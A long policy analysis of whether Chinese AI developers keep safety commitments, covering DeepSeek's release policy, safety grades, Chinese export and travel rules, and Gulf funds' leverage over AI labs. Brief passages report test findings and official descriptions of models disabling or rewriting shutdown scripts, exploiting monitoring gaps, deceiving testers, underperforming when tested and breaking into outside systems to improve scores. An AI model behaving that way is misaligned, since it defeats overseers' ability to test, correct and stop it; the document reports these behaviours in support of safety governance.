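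AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a guest commentary on CnAISDA, described the revision as a second round of commitments from which DeepSeek was "conspicuously absent". A reader called the article highly misleading, replying that companies had not yet signed the revision because it was a plan for the Alliance's future work. The reader added that DeepSeek and other large companies had just disclosed, seven months after signing the original commitments, how they had carried them out.

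The published text gives some support to the view that the revision was a work plan. IT之家's *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) reproduces the text in full, lists no company signatories, and names the members of CnAISDA as the initiators. According to the article, the research institute CAICT planned to work with signatory companies on disclosure and testing as a next step. But Zhang and colleagues report that five companies outside the original 17 signed the revision. If they are right, the revision was more than a work plan, or soon became more than one.

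Both accounts could be true. The five may have signed after the reader wrote, or the Alliance may have wanted signatures only from newcomers, in which case DeepSeek would have had nothing to sign. A dated list of signatories would settle this. Without one, DeepSeek's absence is weak evidence of its attitude to safety, and its actions in late 2026 are much better evidence.

Chinese industry pacts in July and November 2026 dealt specifically with AI agents, but they are too recent to show much about whether firms keep their promises.

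### Few published test results

The broadest measure of conduct is SemiAnalysis's count of published safety results. The nine companies it covered are the eight leading developers and StepFun. For each of their 857 releases since 2021 it looked for a published safety result that it could match to that specific model. China Economic Review gives these totals:

| What SemiAnalysis found | Releases | Share |
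|---|---|---|
| A safety result matched to the model | 31 | 3.6% |
| Of these, available at or before launch | 9 | 1.1% |
| No safety disclosure at all | 813 | 94.9% |

That leaves 13 releases, which presumably came with some safety information but no result for the specific model.

The method may make a firm's record look worse than it is, because it gives no credit for unpublished tests and counts every release equally. The nine firms have released 857 models, an average of about 95 each, so the total must include many small or specialised models that few developers would test for biological risks. Counting only flagship models would be fairer, though the firms might not score any better.

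The period covered also starts more than three years before the Seoul summit, and a developer could not have broken a promise it made in 2024 by releasing a model in 2022. The 3.6% figure doesn't show that Chinese developers publish less than American ones either, because that would require the same count for American releases.

Commitment II of the AIIA text requires signatories to test their models but not to publish the results, so a firm that has published none may have kept it. Commitment V is harder to reconcile with the SemiAnalysis count. Signatories promised to inform the public of potential risks through model documentation or service agreements, and SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for about 95% of releases. A firm could still point to a general warning in its terms of service, but readers could not learn from that whether a particular model can help with a cyberattack.

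The count misses tests whose results were not published, such as DeepSeek's. Chang and Hsiao's *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny* cites a South China Morning Post report that the company had quietly assessed the frontier risks of its models. Zhang and colleagues add that the tests reportedly covered self-replication and cyberattacks. Chang and Hsiao connect such secrecy with the caution of the Chinese authorities. If officials discourage disclosure, low publication rates are weaker evidence of how much firms care about safety. But foreign governments still cannot rely on tests whose scope, date and results are all unknown.

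DeepSeek had been open about some less sensitive matters. *DeepSeek sheds light on data collection for AI training* (Chow) describes a notice in which the company explained how it filters training data and warned of "hallucination" (confident false answers) and abuse. Commitment V calls for this kind of disclosure, but it does not help determine whether a model is too dangerous to release.

More information came out in the autumn of 2026, mostly from outside testers. In October a Chinese AI safety group reported that DeepSeek's latest model had stronger safety controls than earlier versions but could still disable shutdown software, exploit gaps in monitoring and follow deceptive instructions during long tasks, according to AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to assess DeepSeek V4 Pro. Concordia AI published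 its report on 25 November, about 15 weeks after DeepSeek released the model on 13 August and made its weights available for download (Faisal, 2026, *DeepSeek's V4 Pro Rewrote Its Own Shutdown Script*). The report is unusually detailed for a Chinese model, but the public could not use it to judge the release until long after the release was irreversible.

### How the Future of Life Institute grades the firms

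The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, grades AI companies twice a year. For its Summer 2026 index, it collected evidence on nine companies and 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026. It used model documentation, research papers, test results, other public material and a survey sent to the companies. Seven experts, including Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Yi Zeng, who heads a safety institute in Beijing, then graded each company in six areas. The Institute averaged their grades on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+.

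| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D- | C- |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | C- | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | C- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F |

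The three Chinese companies are well behind the American leaders, but so are xAI and the French company Mistral. The Future of Life Institute describes poor safety as a global problem rather than a regional one. Z.ai and Alibaba do comparatively well on current harms, scoring higher than Meta in an area that covers safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, military use and incident handling. Both fail on risk assessment, where reviewers look for dangerous-capability tests and outside testing.

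The Institute attributes even these grades largely to Chinese regulation rather than to the companies' own initiative. None of the three Chinese companies had published a safety framework, and one reviewer described leaving existential safety to government guidance as "complete passivity". The reviewers did credit Z.ai with being more open than its Chinese peers and having some useful arrangements for responding to incidents, and Alibaba with disclosing more than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

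The index is limited for this comparison because it can count private tests only if a company describes them in the survey, and Z.ai was the only one of the three Chinese firms to reply. The experts also chose their own weights, and their individual grades are confidential, so outsiders can't see how much they disagreed. The 0.01 difference between Z.ai and Alibaba is too small to be meaningful.

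Five of the ten indicators for information sharing also give companies credit for taking part in outside schemes, such as the Seoul commitments, the European Union's code of practice or the Institute's own survey. A firm therefore loses marks for staying out of Western-led efforts, and citing its low score as a reason not to invite it would be partly circular. The grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks are less open to this objection, and the Chinese firms' grades are low there too. All three received an F on risk assessment, and on safety frameworks two received a D-minus and one an F.

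The index also shows that Mistral, like Chinese signatories, broke the Seoul promise. Mistral and Z.ai both signed in Seoul, and two years later the Institute was still recommending that each publish a full safety framework. AI Frontiers had earlier called global compliance patchy and said that none of the Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments. That was still true of Z.ai, at least, in June 2026. The leading American firms had published frameworks, though they had retreated from pledges to pause.

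### DeepSeek's risk policy, step by step

DeepSeek has not signed the Seoul commitments, but on 3 December 2026 it published the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary*, which is close to what they require. The fullest account of it is 程 (2026), *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*. The policy covers both models that DeepSeek runs on its own servers and models whose weights it releases. Each kind of release needs its own approval, so a model approved for online use still needs separate approval before DeepSeek can publish its weights.

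DeepSeek first tests a model in its four risk areas, which range from cyberattacks to loss of control. In each area, it asks what the model can do, whether the model tends to do it, and whether the available safeguards reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Liu uses deception to show why tendency is a separate question, since a model that can deceive people may not be inclined to. The available safeguards depend on how the model is released, so DeepSeek has to turn off its server filters when testing a model it wants to release openly.

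The company then compares the model with its rivals and assigns it a tier in each area.

| Tier | The model's level in a risk area | Conditions for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis; safeguards, preferably ones that still work after release; tests without guardrails and consideration of a phased release; approval by the ethics committee |
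| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin; approval by the ethics committee |

Suppose a new model is mediocre at biology but better at hacking than any model people can already download. It would be L1 for biology and L2 for cyberattacks, a difference that an average across all four areas would hide. DeepSeek would have to meet the L2 conditions before releasing the weights.

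A red-line analysis assesses how close a model is to an unacceptable level of danger. DeepSeek refers to the framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and Zhang and colleagues describe its first version, from July 2025. That version sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" at unacceptable levels. A model crosses one of the biological red lines if it makes harmful agents easier to acquire and spread. Crossing a red line can lead to limits on a model's release or further development.

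DeepSeek also has to write down how severe the harm from each risk would be, how likely it is, and how uncertain the estimate is and why. It must also record how much the model adds to existing risks, both by itself and in combination with others. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek does not release the model. Liu expects the company to respond by delaying an open release and adjusting the model.

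DeepSeek's ethics committee oversees all this. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice-chairs, who come from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can also invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews reports that the policy also requires the teams that evaluate safety to be independent of the teams that manage releases.

Finally, DeepSeek promises to publish a model card, a short document about the model, with every general-purpose release. The card must confirm that DeepSeek has assessed the model under the policy, list the risk areas, summarise the test results (including any from outside evaluators) and give the reasons for releasing the model. After release, the company follows public reports and research about the model and takes complaints through a published contact address.

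This goes well beyond the AIIA commitments, because DeepSeek has named the dangers it looks for, the conditions that each tier triggers and the body that decides. The promise on model cards may prove the most useful part, because outsiders can check whether DeepSeek keeps it by looking for test results and reasons for the release in its next model card.

DeepSeek's policy falls short of the Seoul commitments in places. Its tiers move with what other developers release, whereas a Seoul threshold is meant to mark a level of danger. The safety margin is the main safeguard for L3 models, yet ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and does not promise to publish the full analysis. 程 also asks how the company will quantify the margin. As these reports describe it, the policy controls releases but does not include the Seoul promise to stop developing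 a model that no safeguard can make acceptable.

The committee has an obvious conflict of interest, since all its regular members work for the company whose releases they judge. Liu doubts whether AI companies in general will follow rules they wrote themselves when safety conflicts with commercial interests. For now, DeepSeek may not face that conflict often. Concordia AI found V4 Pro less capable than the best open-weight models in every risk area it tested, which would put the model in L1 in all of them. The strict conditions would begin to matter only once a DeepSeek model led other open-weight models in at least one area.

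### Which other firms have a framework?

DeepSeek appears to be the only leading Chinese developer with a published safety framework. The evidence is better for some firms than for others.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul or later | Signed the AIIA commitments | Published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | No | Yes | Yes, since 3 December 2026 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | None by June 2026 |
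| MiniMax | Yes | Yes | None reported |
| Alibaba | No | Yes | None by June 2026 |
| Baidu | No | Yes | None reported |
| Tencent | No | Yes | None reported |
| ByteDance | No | Yes | None reported |
| Moonshot | No | No | None reported |

Alibaba is the clearer of the two large cases. The Future of Life Institute found no safety framework at the company, but credited it with a two-layer approach in which the team behind its Qwen models and a separate security team both work on safety. *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights* (Stan, 2026) reports that in November the company kept the weights of its new flagship closed, unlike those of earlier Qwen flagships. Alibaba can therefore withdraw the model or add filters later, but keeping the weights closed does not indicate which test result would make it do so.

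There is less evidence on Baidu, because the Institute does not grade it. Baidu signed the AIIA commitments, promising to define risk baselines and to set out how it identifies and reduces risks. It may well have internal documents that do this, but it has openly released the weights of two ERNIE models without a public framework for deciding when such a release is safe.

MiniMax is an intermediate case. It plans to finish safety tests on M4 before it opens the weights, as a framework is meant to ensure. But it has not published the standard that M4 has to meet, so if the tests go badly, outsiders will be unable to tell whether MiniMax applied an existing rule or made one up afterwards.

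Whether a Chinese firm has signed a pledge has so far been a poor guide to whether it publishes a framework. Z.ai promised one in May 2024 and still had none two years later, while DeepSeek produced one without having promised to. This could be chance, since there are so few cases. Still, a foreign partner would learn more from reading a firm's next model card than from seeing it sign another pledge.

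## Can a Chinese firm commit itself without Beijing?

A Chinese developer can publish a model card on its own, as DeepSeek has promised to do. Other commitments depend on officials, because the state decides which models may reach the Chinese public, which technology may leave the country and, increasingly, which researchers may travel.

### Who has a say over a developer

No single Chinese agency is in charge of frontier AI. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* sets out how several agencies divide the powers. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) regulates online content, algorithms and data security. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards, the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) plans the economy, and the commerce ministry (MOFCOM) runs export controls. The foreign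 ministry represents China in AI talks but has neither the rank nor the technical staff to direct the others.

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) has the most direct control over developers. A company has to register a generative AI service with it, and developers of large language models also need a security assessment. The underlying rules date from 2023 and focus on prohibited, harmful or politically sensitive material, according to Graylin and colleagues. The CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, is also a deputy head of the Communist Party's Propaganda Department.

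Ownership gives officials another way to influence a firm. The state owns part of DeepSeek, and Graylin and colleagues think investors value the company partly because they expect the state to underwrite its long-term success. Such a firm has little reason to make a promise abroad that its backer would dislike, even without an order from officials. But ownership is probably not their main source of influence, since the same export and travel rules apply to a listed company such as Alibaba.

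The state is also involved in industry pledges. CAICT, which planned to help signatories of the AIIA commitments with disclosure and testing, belongs to MIIT. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) reports that another MIIT body began recruiting companies in July 2026 to help build a safety benchmark. Taking part gives firms some influence over the tests, and the ministry could later make the benchmark compulsory.

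### What became of the summer's export plans

In early July 2026 Reuters reported that MOFCOM had met leading technology firms, including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai, to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The talks covered closed and more open models, including unreleased ones. Officials also raised the idea of making any leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the national security law.

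The Financial Times reported that MOFCOM was considering a narrower plan, according to a summary in OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*. The plan would have limited sending key training data abroad and foreign downloads of model weights, but foreign customers could still have used models on Chinese companies' servers.

The eventual proposal was milder on open weights than either report had suggested. On 16 October, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of technologies banned or restricted for export. The proposal would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers.

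The draft would ban exports of large models trained on "core data" and restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026). Both terms come from China's Data Security Law of 2021 and refer to data whose misuse could harm the country. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the proposed bans also cover AI agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence and core government work. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) says the draft also targets highly ranked models.

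A MOFCOM spokesperson explained the exceptions in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Automatic licences would cover new open-source releases of AI technology, exports for joint research that uses foreign resources, and exports for work on international standards. The ministry intends to issue these licences almost as soon as a firm applies.

The public comment period closed on 15 November, and no final list appears to have followed. But a temporary duty to register has applied since 16 October. Before exporting a listed technology, a firm has to tell MOFCOM the recipient, the recipient's country, the purpose and the expected price. The firm itself judges whether its technology is on the list.

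Within a week, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV reported that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The announcement requires registration but does not mention approval, so the account's wording suggests that registration works partly as permission. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) reports that the same account reassured companies they could keep selling their products as usual.

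The October draft helps explain why Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues in July that they felt no pressure to close their models. Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai had attended the meetings, so at least those three knew about the discussions. More likely, officials had a narrow measure in mind, or they considered a broad one and backed away from it. Either way, Beijing now has a register of planned transfers and a draft list that it can tighten later.

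### If Alibaba wanted a foreign tester

Suppose that the October draft has taken effect as written, and that Alibaba has finished a new flagship model and wants Britain's AI Security Institute to test it for dangerous cyber capabilities before release.

Alibaba would first have to check what the model was trained on and whether its capabilities put it on the list. If the training data included core data, exporting the model would be illegal. If the model were not on the list, Alibaba could send the weights to London without an export licence. A restricted model would be more difficult, and going by the spokesperson's answers, whether Alibaba needed a licence would depend on the form of access.

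| How the institute gets access | Status under the draft, if the model is restricted |
|---|---|
| It sends queries to Alibaba's servers in China | Not a technology export |
| Alibaba runs a copy in its own cloud abroad | An export, but an automatic licence may be available |
| Alibaba sends the weights to the institute | An export that needs a licence, possibly an automatic one if it counts as joint research |
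| Alibaba publishes the weights and the institute downloads them | Open-source release, with an automatic licence |

Under the draft, Alibaba could therefore get an automatic licence to publish the weights, but might need an ordinary one to share them privately with a single safety institute. The spokesperson did not list safety testing among the reasons for an automatic licence. Adding it to the final version would be a small change that foreign governments could usefully request.

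Remote access would be enough for much of the work. Alibaba could turn off its server filters for the institute's account, and testers could try jailbreaks and hacking tasks through the ordinary interface. They could not examine the model's internal workings or test how easily someone could remove its safeguards by retraining it. If Alibaba planned an open release, that last test would be one of the most important.

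The CAC might be involved as well as MOFCOM. Its registration rules are aimed at services for the Chinese public, so a private test abroad might fall outside them, but it also monitors what data leaves China. In September it was examining whether DeepSeek and Moonshot had passed users' queries to Anthropic's Claude, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій* (2026), a Ukrainian article that cites Gizmodo. So Alibaba would be wise to keep real users' conversations out of the test material.

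More powerful bodies could intervene even if Alibaba followed every written rule. Asia Society notes that the NDRC can step into MOFCOM cases that involve strategic technology or national security. In April 2026 the NDRC ordered Meta to unwind its $2 billion purchase of Manus, an AI start-up with Chinese founders. A similar intervention could cut off a tester's access halfway through an evaluation.

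Alibaba's engineers might also be unable to visit London. Some leading AI staff at Alibaba and DeepSeek have needed official approval to go abroad since earlier in 2026, and the families of some AI executives now need it too, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in Newtalk's *怕都跑去美國？ 北京擴大科技人才出境限制令* (2026). Rules in force since 15 September let the authorities bar citizens from leaving China for breaking technology export rules in a way that may endanger the country's industrial or technological security. The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026) describes the restrictions as sweeping. A video call would avoid the travel restrictions, but an engineer who shared restricted technology on it could still be at personal risk.

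Alibaba could probably offer remote testing lawfully, but a cautious company would ask officials first. The ministry gave the exemption for remote access in an answer about commercial services, and three months earlier it had been discussing limits on unreleased models. Even a favourable reply might arrive too late for a test that must finish before launch.

### What regulators mean by safety

Officials are more likely to approve a test if they agree with the tester on its purpose. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and in Chinese policy it has often referred to public order and social stability.

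*AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) is the most detailed recent statement of the official view. China's cybersecurity standards committee, National Technical Committee 260, published it in September under the CAC's guidance, and it is not legally binding. The committee divides risks into flaws in AI technology, dangers from its use, and wider effects on society, which may include AI escaping human control.

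In the preface, the committee warns that AI already shows signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up their own development. It urges people to watch whether the speed and direction of progress will exceed their ability to foresee and control them. One of the framework's five principles is to prevent loss of control, and the committee wants laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response systems that keep AI under human control at all times.

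The committee also says that models may take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, deceive testers, hide their real abilities or refuse users' instructions. The framework describes reported cases in which models disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse once they noticed a test, or broke into real outside systems to improve their scores. These behaviours are similar to those that Concordia AI looked for in DeepSeek's model and to the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

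The committee calls innovation the first priority in the framework, and its long list of risks also includes illegal model outputs and foreign export controls that cut off China's supply of chips. Its opening principles include a call for research into rules that countries could agree on for catastrophic risks.

Two accounts of the 2026 World AI Conference, both in the field notes by Graylin and colleagues, differ on how seriously Chinese institutions take such risks. In the sceptical account, mentioned earlier, Alvin Wang Graylin said that regulators care mainly about information control and laboratories about compliance. He concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far, and that cooperation to stop people using AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects.

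Paul Triolo saw a major change in thinking since the previous year's conference. He found that the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-supported institute that builds and tests models, now treats safety mainly as an engineering problem that needs testing throughout a model's development. He also quotes a leading safety researcher who joked that President Xi Jinping's comments on safety "could have been written by me".

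Graylin and Triolo were partly describing different people. Graylin was reporting on regulators and commercial laboratories, while Triolo paid more attention to research institutes and evaluators, so they could both be right about those groups. But they disagreed about the government. Graylin thought the authorities were still focused on information control and had little interest in loss of control over AI, whereas Triolo saw Xi's speech as groundbreaking and a sign that concern was spreading.

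Framework 3.0 supports Triolo, because the CAC, the main regulator of online content, guided a document that describes models deceiving testers and resisting shutdown. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies says Xi's speech contains his first known reference to loss of control specific to AI. She cautions that "control" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. The framework's examples clearly concern the behaviour of AI systems, which makes Xi's language a little clearer.

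MIIT's planned benchmark supports Graylin's view. Its six dimensions are, in order, content safety, value alignment, robustness, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness. None explicitly mentions loss of control or biological attacks, although the 31 specific risks under them might include both.

The most likely explanation is that officials' thinking has changed faster than their procedures. Regulators can describe a deceptive model in a guidance document and still approve models mainly on their political output. The best place to look for a real change is the CAC's security assessment. If it began to require tests for deception or resistance to shutdown, laboratories would have to take loss of control seriously, even if they still treated safety as compliance. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China, also writing for DigiChina, expects more testing of models' capabilities before release.

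### What CnAISDA can agree to

Foreign safety institutes looking for a Chinese counterpart usually start with CnAISDA, which first appeared at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Its Chinese name translates literally as the China AI Development and Safety Research Network. Its members include an AI governance institute at Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and CAICT and CCID, two institutes tied to MIIT.

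*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that CnAISDA's main job was to represent China in international AI discussions, along with advising the government. It did not test models itself, although several of its members did. Its leaders credibly claimed to have government support, but its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Its listed address and telephone number were Tsinghua's.

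CnAISDA could agree to joint research, a shared vocabulary for incidents or common test methods. It could also introduce a foreign institute to a member that tests models. It has no evident power to make Alibaba hand over a model, and it cannot issue an export licence or approve an engineer's trip. It also cannot bind developers, so the commitments it published in 2025 depended on firms choosing to sign.

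Of its members, the Shanghai AI Laboratory has perhaps the strongest technical team, but Triolo found little public evidence that it could legally demand access to other developers' models before release. It also builds models, so a company might hesitate to show an unreleased one to a competitor.

CAISI, CnAISDA's American counterpart, cannot license models or block their release, and it relies on voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI. But it is a government agency with regular access to those companies' models. Asia Society finds no comparable integration between CnAISDA and Chinese laboratories.

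CnAISDA's influence comes mostly from the people involved, who include Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister; Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist; and Xue Lan, who advises the State Council, China's cabinet. An agreement with them could be a good first draft of something that officials later adopt. A foreign institute that needed access to a particular model would still have to deal with the model's developer and, in some cases, MOFCOM.

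### Does state control weaken a promise or strengthen it?

One could conclude from this that Chinese firms are useless as independent partners. A company may sincerely offer to share a model and then find that Beijing won't allow it. If it goes quiet, the foreign partner may never learn whether the company changed its mind or an official stopped it. The problem is worst for unreleased models, which are the most valuable to test and the ones Beijing most worries about leaking.

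DeepSeek's recent conduct suggests that firms still have some room to act. Within seven weeks of the export draft, Concordia AI published the assessment DeepSeek had commissioned, and DeepSeek published its own risk policy. But officials may have approved both privately. And because Concordia AI is based in Beijing, the assessment does not show that DeepSeek could have given a foreign tester the same access.

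State control may instead make a firm's promises more reliable once Beijing agrees to them. American developers weakened their voluntary pledges to pause when competition increased. Beijing could put a similar pledge into the CAC's security assessment, where it would apply to every large developer, including Moonshot, which has signed neither the Seoul nor the AIIA commitments. A firm that broke the rule could lose access to the Chinese market. The Manus case shows that the authorities will impose heavy costs when they think national security is at stake.

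This argument holds only if someone in government can tell when a firm has broken its promise. Asia Society describes an "expertise-authority gap", in which the people who know how to test frontier models don't work at the agencies with the power to regulate them. The United States has the same problem. China's government may also have a conflict of interest, because a government that owns part of DeepSeek would have to decide whether to punish it.

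Foreign partners could do little to enforce such a promise themselves. They could complain to Beijing, but Beijing would decide whether the rule still served its interests. So far, Beijing has used its powers most clearly to control content and keep technology in China. It is not known to have punished a developer for breaking a promise about frontier safety.

A Chinese firm can publish a safety framework, report test results and exchange ordinary research largely on its own authority, as long as it follows content and secrecy rules. It can probably offer remote testing too, though officials could stop it. The first reading is therefore too pessimistic about these less demanding forms of cooperation. Incident reports that reveal security weaknesses are more likely to need official consent. In September the American and Chinese governments set up their own channel for AI incidents, according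 to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

The second reading matters most for agreed limits on development. No Chinese company can promise that its domestic rivals will also comply, but the state could order all of them to do so. Such limits would therefore need Beijing's agreement, and other countries would still need a way to check compliance.

In cases between these extremes, a foreign partner can ask the firm for proof that it has registered the transfer with MOFCOM, or for a written explanation of why it does not need to. A prompt answer would suggest that the firm has the authority to make the offer. If the firm takes a long time to answer, someone else may be making the decision, and the partner should find out who before relying on the promise.

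## What influence does Gulf money buy over AI laboratories?

Gulf governments' funds have bought shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. These governments lack the legal authority over the three companies that Beijing has over Chinese developers, but they and their funds could use the shareholdings to ask for outside testing if they wanted safer AI, or to seek chips and data centres.

### What the funds hold

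Abu Dhabi's MGX has backed all three laboratories in 2026 alone, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Zawya reports that the Qatar Investment Authority (QIA), a sovereign wealth fund with more than $580 billion, joined three Anthropic funding rounds in a row. *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* (Varghese, 2026) reports that MGX bought more shares when Anthropic went public in November.

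| Date | Laboratory | Size of the whole round | Gulf state investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Anthropic | $13 billion | QIA |
| January 2026 | xAI | $20 billion | MGX |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | $30 billion | MGX (co-lead), QIA |
| March 2026 | OpenAI | $122 billion | MGX (co-lead) |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | $65 billion | MGX, QIA |
| November 2026 | Anthropic (public offering) | $81 billion | MGX |

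The amounts are for whole rounds, and most funds' individual contributions are undisclosed. In May, for example, Anthropic (2026) listed MGX among 18 "significant investors", below the ten firms that led or co-led the round, with no amounts beside the names.

xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which went public in June. Wallstreetcn, the Chinese outlet that published 卜, in *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, also ran a headline that month about the Saudi, Qatari and Kuwaiti sovereign funds putting billions of dollars into SpaceX's offering. A full picture would also need Humain's holdings and any Gulf stakes in Chinese developers. A fund with shares on both sides could put the same request to American and Chinese firms.

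MGX's stake in Anthropic is the easiest to estimate. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it showed an unrealised gain of about $20 billion at the 19 November closing price of $97.17, Varghese reports. The gain alone equals the value of about 206 million shares, and the stake must be larger because MGX also paid something for it. According to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Amazon's 1.94 billion shares made up 14.6% of the company. This implies a total of about 13.3 billion shares, of which MGX owned at least 1.5%. The $1.5 trillion valuation in the same article implies about 18 billion shares, presumably including some that Anthropic has yet to issue, which would lower MGX's minimum stake to 1.1%.

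MGX's gain on Anthropic is larger than the early reports suggested. Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026) described talks in February about investing "hundreds of millions of dollars". By the November close, Anthropic was worth about 4.6 times its February valuation of $380 billion, so even $1 billion invested in February would have gained at most $3.6 billion. MGX must have made most of its gain on other purchases. Varghese writes that MGX already held a stake before the February round, but EnterpriseAM's *MGX backs Anthropic, adding to a rich portfolio* named Qatar's fund as the only known Middle Eastern backer until then. If both are right, a state-backed fund owned part of a leading AI laboratory for a time without the business press knowing.

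### Five ways to influence a laboratory

**Votes** are the most familiar form of investor influence. Shareholders usually elect directors and approve mergers, but they do not decide whether a model is safe to release. Their votes count for even less at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, generally elects most of the board. On matters that go to shareholders, a single special share gives the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes, so MGX would lose any vote in which they opposed it, even if every other shareholder took its side. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can also overrule the trust if the employees side with them.

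A board seat gives an investor more influence than a small block of votes. A director can see test results, question the chief executive and object to a release before it happens. Some investors instead get an observer, who attends meetings but can't vote. Varghese doesn't say whether MGX has board or voting rights at any laboratory, or what percentage it owns. The uncertainty matters most at OpenAI, where the March round was MGX's fifth follow-on investment.

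**A side agreement** is a contract between one investor and the company, separate from the rights that come with its shares. It could require a laboratory to report serious incidents to the investor or to commission an outside test before each major release. It can also limit the investor. According to Lichtenberg, Amazon can convert its Anthropic notes into shares only while its stake is at or below 12%.

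**Conditions on later funding** give an investor repeated chances to check on the company. Google had the right to tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that $10 billion of later funding remained after Google bought shares in November. A fund could use the same mechanism for safety by paying half its money at once and half after an independent evaluator had tested the next model.

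An investor can influence a laboratory without a contract because it can withhold future funding. A laboratory that expects to need the investor again next year may avoid annoying it now, even if the investor makes no threat.

Lichtenberg's account of Anthropic's cloud partners shows that investors can have power over a company without having votes. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic, all in non-voting stock. But Anthropic has committed to spend at least $231 billion on their services, and about 44% of its revenue comes from customers who buy through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. An investor that also provides a company's chips or customers has leverage that a purely financial investor lacks.

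### What five billion dollars buys

A Gulf fund that put $5 billion into a laboratory worth $500 billion after the round would own 1% of the shares. At one vote per share, it would have 1% of the votes, enough to decide only a very close ballot.

Now suppose the whole round is $40 billion and the fund will invest its $5 billion only if the laboratory accepts outside testing before each release. How seriously the laboratory takes this condition depends on who else would put in the $5 billion.

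| If the Gulf fund withdraws | Effect on the laboratory |
|---|---|
| Others invest $5 billion at the same price | None |
| Others invest $5 billion, but at a 10% discount | It gives up 1.11% of its shares instead of 1% |
| Others invest only $4 billion | It is $1 billion short, or 2.5% of the round |
| Nobody else invests | It is $5 billion short, or 12.5% of the round |

If other investors would pay the same price, the fund has no leverage, however much it invests. If they would pay 10% less, the laboratory would have to give up an extra 0.11% of itself, worth about $560 million, to raise the same amount from them. It should then accept the fund's testing programme only if the programme would cost less than that, including the cost of any delay. The fund can ask for more if the laboratory couldn't raise the full amount elsewhere, because without the fund's money it would have to cancel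 some chip orders or training runs.

An investor's leverage therefore comes from money that no one else would replace on similar terms. Several funds have more leverage when they act together. Three Gulf funds investing $5 billion each would supply $15 billion of the $40 billion round, and the laboratory would struggle to replace that money quickly.

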